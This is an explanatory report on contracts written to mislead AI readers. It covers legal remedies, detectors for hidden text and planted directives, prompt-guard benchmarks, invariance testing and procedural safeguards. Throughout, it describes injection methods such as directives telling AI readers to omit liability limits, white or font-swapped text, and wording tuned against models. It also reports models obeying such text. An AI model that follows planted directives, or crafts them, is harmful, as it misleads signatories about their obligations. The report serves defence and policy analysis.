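A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term without finding fraud. Most American courts require both an unfair process, such as hidden terms or no real choice, and an unreasonably one-sided result. A directive that makes AI readers omit a clause is good evidence of unfair process. In states such as California, where strong evidence on one element can make up for weaker evidence on the other, such a directive might lead a court to refuse to enforce even a moderately harsh term.

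The customer still has to show that the term itself is bad enough, and a limit of three months' fees between two businesses may be harsh but not unusual. Courts are also much more willing to protect consumers than companies. If she wins, the court will usually strike out or narrow the term, and the vendor could then owe her far more than $3,000.

Section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts may work better when an AI reads the agreement. It removes a term from a standard form if the drafter had reason to believe that the other party would not have signed if she had known the term was there. The official comment allows a court to infer that the drafter had reason to believe this when the term is bizarre or oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. The inference is stronger if the drafter hid the term.

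Under this rule, the customer need not prove that the vendor's sentence changed her own AI reader's output. The court looks at what the vendor had reason to believe, and an instruction to leave out the limit is evidence of that. Records showing that the vendor tested many versions and kept the one whose limit AI readers reported least often would be stronger evidence. The vendor would answer that it expected customers to complain about the limit but still accept the agreement, which may well be true for a borderline term.

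Section 211(3) also has a narrow reach in practice. Arizona's courts have adopted it, but many states apply the idea only to insurance policies, if at all. A customer in most other states would have to ask the court to extend the law.

### Unfair-terms law

European consumers have stronger protection. Under EU Directive 93/13, a term that the consumer didn't negotiate does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. She doesn't have to prove that the business intended to deceive her or that an AI reader misled her. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair also includes one giving the business the exclusive right to interpret the contract. A choice-of-model clause resembles such a term if the business runs the named model itself, though the two are not quite the same.

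Courts can't assess the price or the main subject of the contract for fairness if the business stated them in plain, intelligible language. The standard is whether an average, reasonably observant consumer could understand the wording. A clause can therefore meet this standard even if AI readers tend to misreport it. The Directive doesn't protect the small firm in the example, because it covers only individuals acting outside their trade or profession.

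Another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers a business's conduct as well as its contract terms. It forbids misleading actions and omissions that are likely to cause an average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. Since 2022, consumers harmed by such practices have been entitled to remedies including compensation and, where relevant, ending the contract. An instruction aimed at AI readers could count as hiding material information, but a business would argue that an average consumer reads the page herself.

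### Lawyers' duty of truthfulness

The professional rules that Bush and Gray list for court filings mostly concern candour to a tribunal and fairness in litigation. For contract negotiations, the closest of the American Bar Association's model rules are 4.1 and 8.4(c). Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to another person, while Rule 8.4(c) forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation in general. Rule 8.4(c) is more useful because it does not require a statement or a human listener.

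A bar regulator would have to prove that the lawyer acted dishonestly. That would be fairly easy if the lawyer hid instructions in white text, but hard if the clause was visible and resembled an ordinary interpretation provision. The rules also let lawyers praise their client's position, and they impose no general duty to volunteer facts to the other side that don't help the client. If the vendor's sales staff or its AI system wrote the clause, there may be no lawyer to discipline. Even a successful complaint would not get the customer her money back.

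### The drafter's best defences

The vendor will first invoke the duty to read, under which people who sign a contract are generally bound by its terms whether or not they read them. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner lost her claim over a faulty cigarette machine because she had signed an order form that excluded the seller's liability in small print. The vendor can argue that it printed the limit clearly and that the customer chose to read a summary instead.

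The duty to read carries less weight when the other party committed fraud. Under section 172 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, carelessness makes a party's reliance on a misrepresentation unjustified only if it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. Some American courts are stricter and reject reliance on any statement that the written contract plainly contradicts. A customer who can prove intentional deception is in a better position than one who can show only an ambiguous nudge.

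The vendor may also say that every word was true and in plain sight. This is probably its strongest defence of a framing cue, and rightly so, because businesses need to be able to describe their terms and explain why they chose them. A rule against any true sentence that might influence a language model would make ordinary recitals dangerous. The defence is much weaker for a review directive, whose only purpose is to change what someone else's AI reader reports. The vendor could claim that it was keeping summaries short, but it would have to explain why it chose to leave out the limit on liability.

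Finally, the vendor can point out that the customer chose the tool. The provider probably warned her that it makes mistakes, and a better model might have ignored the directive. But a victim's carelessness is generally no defence to intentional fraud, so a vendor that deliberately exploited a known weakness should not escape liability because the customer could have bought something better. If the vendor only wrote an awkward clause that a cheap model misread, the loss should normally fall on the customer or, if the tool's terms allow it, on the tool's provider.

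The result changes if the vendor supplies the AI reader. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misdescribed the rules for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the customer could have found the correct rules elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the site against another. A vendor that offers a "summarise this contract" button would find it harder to rely on the customer's duty to read.

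### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system that reads the text rather than the person who writes it. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their output. Where appropriate, their providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, a description that fits planted instructions well.

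The high-risk list includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. It also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which the Act's preamble limits to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator that drafts binding awards would probably be high-risk. A tool that only sorts files or anonymises documents would not, and a provider may be able to exclude a system that does only preparatory work if it poses no significant risk. Summarising a contract for a judge might not count as preparatory, since a misleading summary can decide the case.

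These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties for systems on the list, including systems for courts, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

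The Act's high-risk category leaves out most of the AI tools that people use to read agreements before signing. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because a tenant uses it to check a lease, and the same is true of software that reviews contracts for a company. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, but this does not amount to a duty to make them summarise leases correctly.

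The EU AI Act places no duty on the drafter. It regulates those who build, sell and deploy AI systems, and the author of a misleading contract need not do any of these. Its ban on manipulative AI covers systems that distort people's behaviour, not text that distorts a system's output. Even for a court's own tool, the Act's security duty is poorly suited to framing cues, because a recital about market practice may be both a cue and evidence that the model should consider.

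The Act also doesn't give a misled signatory compensation. She can complain to a regulator, and if a high-risk system contributed to a decision with legal effects for her, she may be entitled to an explanation of its role. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a bad bargain.

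## Which technical safeguards catch manipulated contracts?

The law offers a misled signatory so little that she is better off finding the manipulation before she signs. Different tools catch different kinds of manipulation. A program that compares the page with the underlying file can find white text, but it will miss an instruction to the AI reader printed in black. A classifier that checks every sentence may flag that instruction but still pass a true remark about market practice. To test whether such a remark affects the AI reader's answer, the signatory's software has to change the contract and check whether the answer changes.

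### Text that people can't see

Software can extract a PDF's text layer, and it can also draw the page as an image and recognise the letters in it using optical character recognition (OCR). If a sentence is in the text layer but not in the image, a person looking at the page can't see it.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a detector built on this comparison. The tool searches a document block by block for wording similar to ten known phrases, such as a request for a positive review. When it finds a match, it draws that part of the page, runs OCR on the image and lists the words that appear only in the text layer. It raises an alarm if the suspicious words are among them. The hiding method hardly matters, because white letters, tiny letters, text beyond the edge of the page and text under a picture all produce the same mismatch. OCR can read some near-white letters that people would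 miss, so the tool blurs faint areas first, which should help against the very faint colours that Collu and colleagues warned about.

The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 of Murray's test files. It also found the prompts in 113 real documents, mostly CVs and academic preprints, and correctly did not flag six documents whose prompts were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML 2025 conference, it raised three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.09%. Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop.

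The perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it sounds, because Murray found most of them by searching the web for phrases like those on the tool's list. A directive in contract language might match none of the ten phrases, and the tool would not compare that block with the page. A version for contracts would need a better first step, or it could compare every block, which would probably cause more false alarms because contract files are messy. Heimann and colleagues found stray spaces inside words in 90% of a sample of private contracts and in every contract in a public sample.

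A full comparison could also catch a trick that involves no instruction. A PDF's font can display one character where the text layer contains another, so the page might show a liability limit of $500,000 while the AI reader receives $5,000. A tool that starts by looking for suspicious phrases would skip both numbers because neither resembles a prompt. Murray's font test covered only text that the font made invisible.

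Many systems convert a PDF to plain text before screening it, which removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detectors on one-page PDFs they had generated. Meta's Prompt Guard, given only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hidden instructions. A detector that also used the file's drawing commands, such as coordinates, colours and font sizes, caught 971 of 973. It wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%.

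These files all came from one generator, and the attacker never adapted. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested the detector on acrostics, a hiding method it had not trained on. It ranked the altered file above its harmless version only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another classifier, which used only text, got a perfect score by learning marker words that the generator had left behind. The researchers rightly discounted that result, and buyers should ask about similar shortcuts when a vendor advertises near-perfect detection.

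Software can also remove hidden text before the model reads the file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for grant applications, along with a log of suspicious content and digital fingerprints of the file before and after cleaning. For a contract, the log may be as useful as the cleaning, because it would alert the customer to the attempted manipulation. The paper reports no test results, and Bicakci accepts that no list of hiding methods can be complete. Contract software would also have to preserve tracked changes and comments somewhere, because lawyers use them during negotiations.

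### Prompt guards meet contract language

None of this helps with a directive that anyone can read. The usual defence is a prompt guard, a small classifier that screens text for injected instructions before it reaches the main model. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven guards on 683 private contracts from a commercial review service and 510 public ones from US securities filings.

The researchers first ran the guards on unaltered contracts to measure their false positive rates, the share of harmless documents each guard flags. A guard based on a model called DistilBERT flagged 92.39% of the private contracts and all of the public ones. Four of the eleven guards flagged more than 40% of each collection. The smallest guard in Meta's Prompt Guard 2 series flagged no unaltered contracts, but it also missed almost every planted instruction.

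Length explains part of the problem. Most of the guards read a contract in pieces of 512 tokens, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document. If a guard wrongly flags a share *f* of pieces, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless contract with *n* pieces is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The median contract had 13 pieces, so a 5% error rate per piece would give a 49% chance of at least one error per contract if errors were independent. Errors within one contract are not independent, but the calculation shows how a guard that seems accurate on chat messages can become unusable on long agreements.

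To measure detection, Heimann and colleagues planted nine directives, one at a time, in 60 contracts from each collection. They compared each altered contract with its own original and reported a "paired AUC", which is roughly the chance that the guard gives the altered copy the higher score. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. These are the results for some of the guards and for two language models that they tested as an alternative:

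| Detector | False positives, private | False positives, public | Paired AUC, private | Paired AUC, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.563 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.519 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.969 |
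| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Horizon Labs guard looks best among the classifiers, but it also scored 0.83 and 0.73 when the inserted text was harmless. Much of what it detects is the insertion itself, regardless of content.

Heimann and colleagues also wrote five simple search patterns for stock phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The patterns flagged 0.29% of the private contracts and none of the public ones, and they caught the two direct overrides among the nine directives. No guard clearly caught more directives than the patterns did without also raising more false alarms.

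To find out why the guards did so badly, the researchers had them score 504 sentences that varied an instruction's purpose separately from its wording. Most guards gave similar scores to harmful and harmless instructions. An opening phrase telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions usually raised the score a lot. ProtectAI v2's score rose almost as much for "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", a phrase lawyers use routinely. Few ordinary clauses address an AI system, yet most guards gave slightly lower scores to directives that did.

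A guard may also detect a directive on its own but miss it when other text surrounds it, which Heimann and colleagues call dilution. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four crudest directives on their own but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. PIGuard detected all four on their own and flagged 54% of the contracts. Splitting a contract into smaller pieces would reduce dilution, but there would be more pieces to check, and some guards flag almost any short fragment.

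Splitting contracts into smaller pieces wouldn't help guards catch the directives that resemble contract drafting, because eight of the eleven guards recognised at most two of those five even in isolation. Testing a guard on the buyer's own documents isn't enough either, because its score can change with the subject of the directives. When Heimann and colleagues changed the subject from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's score on the same private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while the score of a guard made by deepset fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

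### Asking a language model to look for directives

The two Claude models in the table worked from a written prompt instead of special training. They had to decide whether an excerpt contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader, using a two-part test of whom an instruction targets and what effect it has. Opus 4.8 separated the altered contracts from their originals perfectly. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, came close, but unlike Opus, it flagged the harmless request to report the contract's effective date at least 80% of the time.

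Heimann and colleagues then combined the models in a two-stage cascade. Haiku screens the whole contract, Opus checks only what Haiku flags, and the system raises an alarm only if Opus flags it too. The cascade caught 90% of the planted directives, stopped flagging the effective-date request and raised no false alarms on ordinary contracts. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone and was 6.5 times cheaper than Opus alone. Opus can't recover the 10% of directives that Haiku misses, because they never reach the second stage.

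The reported false positive rates of zero may rest on fewer contracts than described. Heimann and colleagues describe the rates as covering every contract, but Haiku's 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives those percentages. If the Opus figures also rest on 60 contracts per collection, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

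That uncertainty matters because manipulated contracts are probably rare. Suppose one contract in a thousand contains a directive, and a screen catches 90% of directives but wrongly flags 1.67% of harmless contracts. The screen will raise about 18 alarms per thousand contracts, and only about one will be real. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless contracts, nearly half its alarms would be real.

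No guard could distinguish scope claims from harmless insertions. The language models caught some, and Haiku caught more than Opus, which applied the test more strictly. In a cascade, Opus makes the final decision and will dismiss some of the claims that Haiku finds. An alarm may be the wrong response to a claim that could be true. The software would be more useful if it marked the claim as unverified and, when the claim mentions a side letter, told the customer to ask for the letter.

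Results may also be worse outside the study. Heimann and colleagues work for a company that sells contract review based on language models, so they have an interest in showing that such models beat standard guards. They wrote both the nine directives and the detection prompt with the same classification of attacks in mind. As a partial check, they had a GPT-6 model write new directives without seeing theirs. Most guards did about as well on these as on the originals, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse, which suggests that those two had relied on particular phrases. The study covers only English-language US commercial contracts, and each altered contract targets a single review question.

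They also didn't test a drafter who keeps rewriting a directive until the screen passes it. Defences that look strong against fixed attacks usually get much weaker against attackers who adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model when attackers adapted. A vendor that can buy the customer's screening tool can adapt its directive this way before publishing its form.

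### Does irrelevant wording change the answer?

Invariance testing checks whether an AI's interpretation of a contract stays the same after a change that should make no legal difference, such as removing a suspicious sentence. It suits framing cues better than a screen does, because nobody has to judge whether a remark is true.

Software engineers call the general technique metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the correct output but know how a change to the input should affect it, as is usual with contracts. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists such changes, including adding an irrelevant sentence, swapping names and substituting synonyms, none of which should normally change the answer.

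Take a software contract with this clause: "The vendor's total liability under this agreement will not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim." The vendor has added a remark that such limits are usual in its industry. The customer asks her AI reader whether the limit is unusually low, and her software repeats the question with these changes:

| Change | Expected effect on the answer |
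|---|---|
| Remove the remark about the industry | None |
| Write "will be no more than" for "will not exceed" | None |
| Swap the two companies' names but keep their roles | None, apart from the names |
| Raise the limit to 24 months' fees | More favourable to the customer |
| Limit the customer's liability and not the vendor's | Reversed, since the clause now protects the customer |

If the warning appears only after the software removes the vendor's opinion of its own clause, the first answer depended on that opinion. The test includes the last two changes because an AI reader that labels every limit normal would pass the other three.

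Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, define a measure for each kind of change. Let *x* be the original text, *τ*(*x*) the altered text and *f* the AI reader. For changes that should not matter, the measure is invariance:

Inv(*f*) = E[ 1{*f*(*x*) = *f*(*τ*(*x*))} ].

For changes that should matter, it is change alignment:

Align(*f*) = E[ 1{*f*(*τ*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*)} ].

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over all the tests. Invariance is the share of irrelevant changes that leave the answer unchanged, and alignment is the share of material changes that alter it. A reader that always gives the same answer scores 1 on invariance and 0 on alignment. This definition of alignment also counts changes in the wrong direction, such as when the reader calls the 24-month limit harsher than the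 three-month one.

In experiments on Chinese criminal law, researchers asked the model to name the statutes that apply to a case. For material changes, they used a stricter score that compared the model's new answer with the correct one, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.74. When they added text that should not affect the result, such as a fabricated authority or a demand for a particular verdict, GPT-5.2 named the same statutes as before in only 5.7% of cases. Telling it to reason through the law step by step did not help, and the figure was then 4.0%.

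Chen and colleagues' own system, LexGuard, scored 0.84 for material changes and kept its answer in 26.0% of the cases with irrelevant additions. One model argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, and a conventional logic program then checks whether the facts they extract satisfy each statute's conditions. A similar program might suit a contract with precise thresholds and deadlines, but it would have trouble with a term like "reasonable efforts".

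The 5.7% figure probably overstates the danger for contracts. A criminal case in the data often involves four or five statutes, and adding or dropping one counts as a change. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked again without an attack. The attacks were mostly instructions, and only the fabricated authority resembles a framing cue. The evidence for LexGuard is also limited. In one set of 38 cases, it named exactly the right statutes in only four before any attack, so the reported 50% attack success rate for that set represents two cases.

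A customer's software would need to repeat its question many times to get a reliable result. In the earlier example of a framing cue, the remark cut the chance of a warning from 50% to 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large by the usual statistical standard, the software would have to ask its question about 66 times with the remark and 66 times without it. Testing every sentence of a 200-sentence contract this way would take more than 13,000 queries. The software could instead remove all the recitals and commentary at once, and test single sentences only if the answer changes.

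Removing sentences doesn't remove tuning in the choice of synonyms or the order of conditions. Another model could reword the whole clause before the AI reader sees it, which might disrupt the tuned wording, but a careless paraphrase can change the legal meaning. Invariance tests also can't detect a mistake that the AI reader makes on every version. Someone must also decide which words are legally irrelevant, and this is a legal judgment when the vendor claims that a recital affects how a court would read the clause.

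### Narrow questions and cited passages

The customer can also ask questions that leave less room for framing. "What is the most the vendor could owe us, and which clause says so?" is safer than "Is this contract fair?" An ordinary program can then check that the quoted passage appears word for word in the contract and comes from the operative text (the definitions, rights, duties, limits and deadlines) rather than a recital. Heimann and colleagues recommend checking answers against the cited text to catch plain false statements, which their detectors were not built to find.

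A program of this kind doesn't interpret the contract, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the value of such a check in a different task, in which an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code that inspected the replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That filter could search for a secret the operator already knew, but a program that checks quotations has nothing to search for when the AI reader leaves a clause out.

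The main weakness of cited passages is therefore that they can omit relevant text, and evidence capture exploits this. The software could reduce the risk by giving the model one clause at a time with a specific question, such as whether the clause promises a measurable level of service. A directive in section 14 would then not be in the model's input when it processes the schedule on page 20. However, the software would still have to include the definitions and exceptions that the clause depends on, and the drafter could put a directive in those.

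Even a genuine quotation may have played no part in the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a way to test this on legal material that includes non-disclosure agreements. The researchers keep the facts fixed, replace the authority that the question asks about, and record whether the verdict changes. They also check whether the model had settled on its verdict before it first named the authority. Contract software could run a similar test by changing a $3,000 limit in the cited clause to $300,000. If the AI reader still reports $3,000, it got the number from somewhere else.

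As with the insurance disputes, the wording of even a narrow question can push the model towards one answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neutral questions with yes-or-no and agree-or-disagree versions, on test sets that include German and Polish contract clauses. In a task about recognising definitions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave the positive answer for 1,157 of 1,337 items when the question was neutral and for 1,290 when asked whether it agreed. Asking for the amount of the limit, "if any", avoids inviting a yes.

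### Panels of different models

The customer can also ask models from several companies the same question. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that disagreement between models is a useful signal because an attacker can't easily control it. Comparing answers should work best for directives and factual questions. If one model obeys a directive and reports no liability limit, while another quotes the limit, a person can read the clause to see which is right.

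Disagreement is much less informative when the question calls for judgment. In the earlier example of a vendor tuning its wording, a majority vote amplified a bias that the models shared. With the same assumed numbers, three models would disagree about the untuned clause 74% of the time, but about a clause tuned to sway all of them only 58% of the time. Successful tuning would make the panel look more certain, so agreement doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the clause.

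Models from different companies also shared a weakness in the experiments on keeping secrets, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret, although Claude took longer to do so. A customer who already uses three language models would probably gain more by adding a program that checks quotations, or one that compares the page with the text layer, than by adding a fourth model.

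## What rules of procedure would protect the weaker signatory?

Technical checks help only the people who run them, and many signatories won't. Rules of procedure could instead put duties on the drafter, the litigants or whoever decides the dispute. Most of the proposals are untested, and a well-funded party would look for ways to exploit each one.

### Disclosing the query

Arbel and Hoffman propose rules for litigants who offer a model's reading of a contract as evidence. In their example, a manufacturer's lawyer asks a model whether a sales forecast was binding, and the model gives an 87% probability that it was. She would have to disclose to the other side the model and version, the prompt, any system instructions, the settings, and the harness, including any web access or record of past chats. The other side could then run a competing query on the same contract. The judge could ask both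 sides to show how much the answer depends on the wording of the question, or appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

They also want severe and visible penalties for fabricated outputs, and for underhanded steering of a model, which they compare to bribing an expert.

These rules target the choice of model and prompt after a dispute begins. They do little about a review directive or framing cue in the contract, because an honest query would include them too. Disclosure puts little burden on the party offering the evidence and most of it on the opponent, who has to rerun the query and understand the result.

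If a lawyer discloses only what is needed to repeat one query, the court won't see the nine others the lawyer discarded. A rule could require litigants to disclose every run, but a lawyer could evade it by using a private account. American federal courts also generally protect the work of consultants who will not testify from disclosure, so a company could have one consultant search for a favourable prompt and give only that prompt to its expert witness. Or it could hand over 50,000 runs to a sole trader who can't afford to analyse them. It may work better for both sides to submit their questions to the court before either sees an official answer, and for a neutral person to run them all. Each side could still test questions in private, but the judge would see the answers to both sides' questions.

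Judges can consult models too. Arbel and Hoffman compare asking a model how people ordinarily use a word to opening a dictionary, and they ask judges who do this to disclose it. A judge who uploads the contract and asks what the parties would have agreed has in effect commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. Arbel and Hoffman say she should tell the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings she intends to use, or leave the task to a neutral expert.

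Brazil requires less disclosure. Judges there may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, although the court's systems must log its use automatically (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). The log helps auditors, but a litigant who doesn't know that the court used a model to read her contract has little reason to ask for the log.

### A promise not to address the machine

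Robert Nogacki of Kancelaria Skarbiec suggests a clause in which each party states whether it uses AI to analyse documents and promises not to put any content addressed to automated systems in its own documents. This would prohibit review directives while placing almost no burden on an honest drafter.

A rule requiring the vendor to state before signing that the contract contains no text addressed to machines would help a customer who needs a false statement to prove misrepresentation. If the contract does contain such text, she can cite the vendor's statement.

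A drafter could keep this promise and still use scope claims and framing cues. The promise might itself act as a cue, by making an AI reader less suspicious of a document that claims to contain nothing aimed at machines. A broad promise could also cover harmless text, such as image descriptions for blind people's screen-reading software, and give the stronger party an excuse to accuse the weaker one of a breach. It would be safer to prohibit only text meant to distort or restrict what an AI reader reports.

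Nogacki's clause would also have the parties agree to treat each other's documents as untrusted input. Telling the model to do so may achieve little on its own. He reports that Collu and colleagues repeated their peer-review experiment on GPT-5.2 with a warning not to follow any instructions in the PDF. The hidden text still raised the average rating from 7.30 to 9.82.

### An agreed operative text

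To deal with framing cues, Nogacki proposes that the parties agree on a shorter version of the contract for AI readers, containing only the operative text, without recitals, citations or claims about market practice. The parties would still sign the full version. If an AI reader assesses the two versions differently, someone should find out why. A recital can have legal effect, so the difference may be legitimate, and Nogacki therefore wants a lawyer to prepare the shorter text.

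Preparing an operative text is a reasonable expense for a company acquisition but not for a $200 subscription. A vendor could prepare one for its standard form and spread the cost over all its customers, but it would then control both versions. It could move favourable wording into a definition or leave out a qualification. For example, the operative text might limit liability to 24 months' fees, while a note in the full contract excludes most charges from the meaning of "fees". The customer's AI reader would then summarise the operative text accurately but omit the exclusion.

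If a rule let the customer rely on the operative text whenever the versions conflict, the vendor would have a reason to make that text complete. The rule would not prevent subtler tuning, because both versions would contain it.

### A reader chosen after the dispute begins

A court or other neutral body could choose the AI model after a dispute arises, so that the drafter could not name it in the contract. The drafter would then find it harder to tune the wording to suit it. How much harder depends on whether different models react to the same wording in the same way.

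In the earlier example, a vendor tested twenty wordings on one model and raised its chance of a favourable reading from 0.55 to 0.74. Suppose it now expects the court to pick one of five models at random, so it keeps the wording with the best average result across all five. If the correlation between any two models' reactions is *ρ*, the standard deviation of that average is

0.10 × √((1 + 4*ρ*) / 5).

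With *ρ* = 0, this is about 0.045, and the best of twenty wordings gives the vendor a chance of about 0.63. The second column of results uses *ρ* = 0.54, the correlation between models' errors in Arbel and Hoffman's test of 119 contracts.

| Model that reads the contract | Unrelated reactions | Correlation of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| The one model the vendor tuned for | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One of five models the vendor tested | 0.63 | 0.70 |
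| A sixth model the vendor could not test | 0.55 | 0.68 |

If the models' reactions are unrelated, using a model that the vendor couldn't test removes the vendor's whole advantage. If the reactions are as similar as in the last column, the vendor keeps about two-thirds of it. Nobody has measured how closely models' reactions to contract wording correlate, so the last column is only an illustration.

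Rodrigo Badaró, a member of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), would prefer each court to have its own AI tool, which the council would audit, according to Correio Braziliense's *'Sem cuidados, não teremos Justiça', diz conselheiro do CNJ sobre IA* (2026). Litigants would then have no say in the court's choice of model. But a company with thousands of cases before the same tool could learn how it reacts, so choosing at random from several audited tools would be better.

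The public would pay for such tools in court, and the parties would usually pay in arbitration. But a judge who appoints an expert under Rule 706 can make the customer pay part of the fee. Because arbitral institutions depend on companies for business, someone independent should decide which models are eligible.

### Limits on choice-of-model clauses

Two companies that bargain over a contract may have good reasons to name the AI model that will interpret it. Arbel and Hoffman would require such a choice-of-model clause before anyone uses AI to fill gaps in an unusual, one-off deal, because the clause shows that both parties want AI used this way. That reasoning doesn't apply to standard forms, where the clause shows only what the drafter wants.

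Legislators could ban these clauses in standard forms, but a ban would also deprive some customers of a cheap way to settle a small dispute. Alternatively, the clause could bind only the drafter, leaving the customer free to reject the named model once a dispute begins. Companies would object that she could try the model privately and accept it only if it agreed with her. The objection is fair, and some companies would respond by not naming a model or by charging more. But the company itself had the chance to test the model before writing its form.

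A company could also avoid the limit by naming an arbitral forum that uses the model it prefers. In the United States, federal law overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements for worse treatment, so a state might be unable to prevent this. It is unclear how far that law would protect a process in which an AI makes most of the decision.

### A right to a human decision

A draft from the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center, SVAMC (2023), tells arbitrators not to delegate their responsibility for the decision. In Brazil, the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) calls for human review when judges use generative AI to help produce rulings. A right to a human decision-maker limits what a drafter gains by choosing an automated forum, because a person can recognise a review directive and ignore it. The right offers less protection against framing cues,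 which also sway people, especially if the decision-maker reads the AI's summary first.

The CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), its guidance to courts on prompt injection, warns that human review can become a formality when judges have many cases. To review an AI's output properly, judges need to see its sources, any suspicious passages and the points on which it was uncertain. A rule could also require the decision-maker to read the disputed clause before seeing the AI's draft.

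Human decisions cost more and take longer than AI ones, so if an AI arbitrator is likely to rule quickly for a customer, the company could insist on a human hearing that she can't afford. The right to a human hearing should therefore belong to the weaker signatory, and the company should pay the extra cost in small claims.

### Testing forms on the public's behalf

Most of these rules help only after a dispute arises. Before then, a legal-aid service or consumer organisation could test a standard form much as its drafter can. It could ask popular AI readers the questions customers ask, then remove the recitals and commentary and ask again to see whether the answers change. It could also search for directives, measure the effect of framing cues and try any model the contract names. These tests would offer some protection against all three routes.

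Detecting the framing cue in the earlier example took 66 runs with the remark and 66 without it. Testing ten questions on five models this way would take 6,600 runs, which would cost $132 at an assumed price of two cents each. For a form with a million customers, that is about a hundredth of a cent per customer. Staff to choose the questions and check the results would cost much more, and public funds or a levy on companies could pay for them.

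The test results would be useful even if no individual could prove that her own AI reader misled her, because EU law already lets consumer organisations ask a court to stop a company using unfair terms. But a company could run drafts through the public tool until one passed, then advertise the result. To guard against this, the organisation would have to keep some of its questions and models secret and retest the form after publication.

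### Openness against secrecy

If a forum uses an AI reader to decide disputes and publishes its model and prompt, a customer can check for a slanted question, but a company can use the same information to tune its contracts. Keeping the model and prompt secret makes tuning harder, but the customer then has to trust the forum.

The company needs to know the forum's prompt before it writes the contract, whereas the customer mainly needs it when a reading goes against her. A forum could therefore keep its prompt secret until it decides the case. To prove that it hasn't changed the prompt in the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash in advance. A hash is a short code computed from the text that would be different if anyone edited the text, but it doesn't reveal what the text says. This works well only once, because if the forum uses the same prompt again, a company with many disputes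 can learn it from the first case and tune its next contracts to it.

Bicakci proposes a way for outsiders to check an AI evaluation of a grant application while the model and prompt stay secret. The model runs in a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read. For each application, the system produces a signed packet containing

{*H*orig, *H*can, *H*I, *H*O, *M*, *A*, *τ*, *O*}.

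*O* is the AI's evaluation and *τ* is the time. The four *H*s are the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full input to the model and the output. *M* is the fingerprint of the software, model, scoring rules and prompt, and *A* is the processor's signed statement that it loaded them. The agency publishes the approved fingerprints beforehand. If the packet's fingerprint is one of these and the signatures are valid, an auditor has good evidence that the approved system evaluated that file and that nobody changed the result.

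Bicakci stresses that a valid packet doesn't show that the evaluation was fair or correct. A contract tuned to mislead the model would still produce a valid packet.

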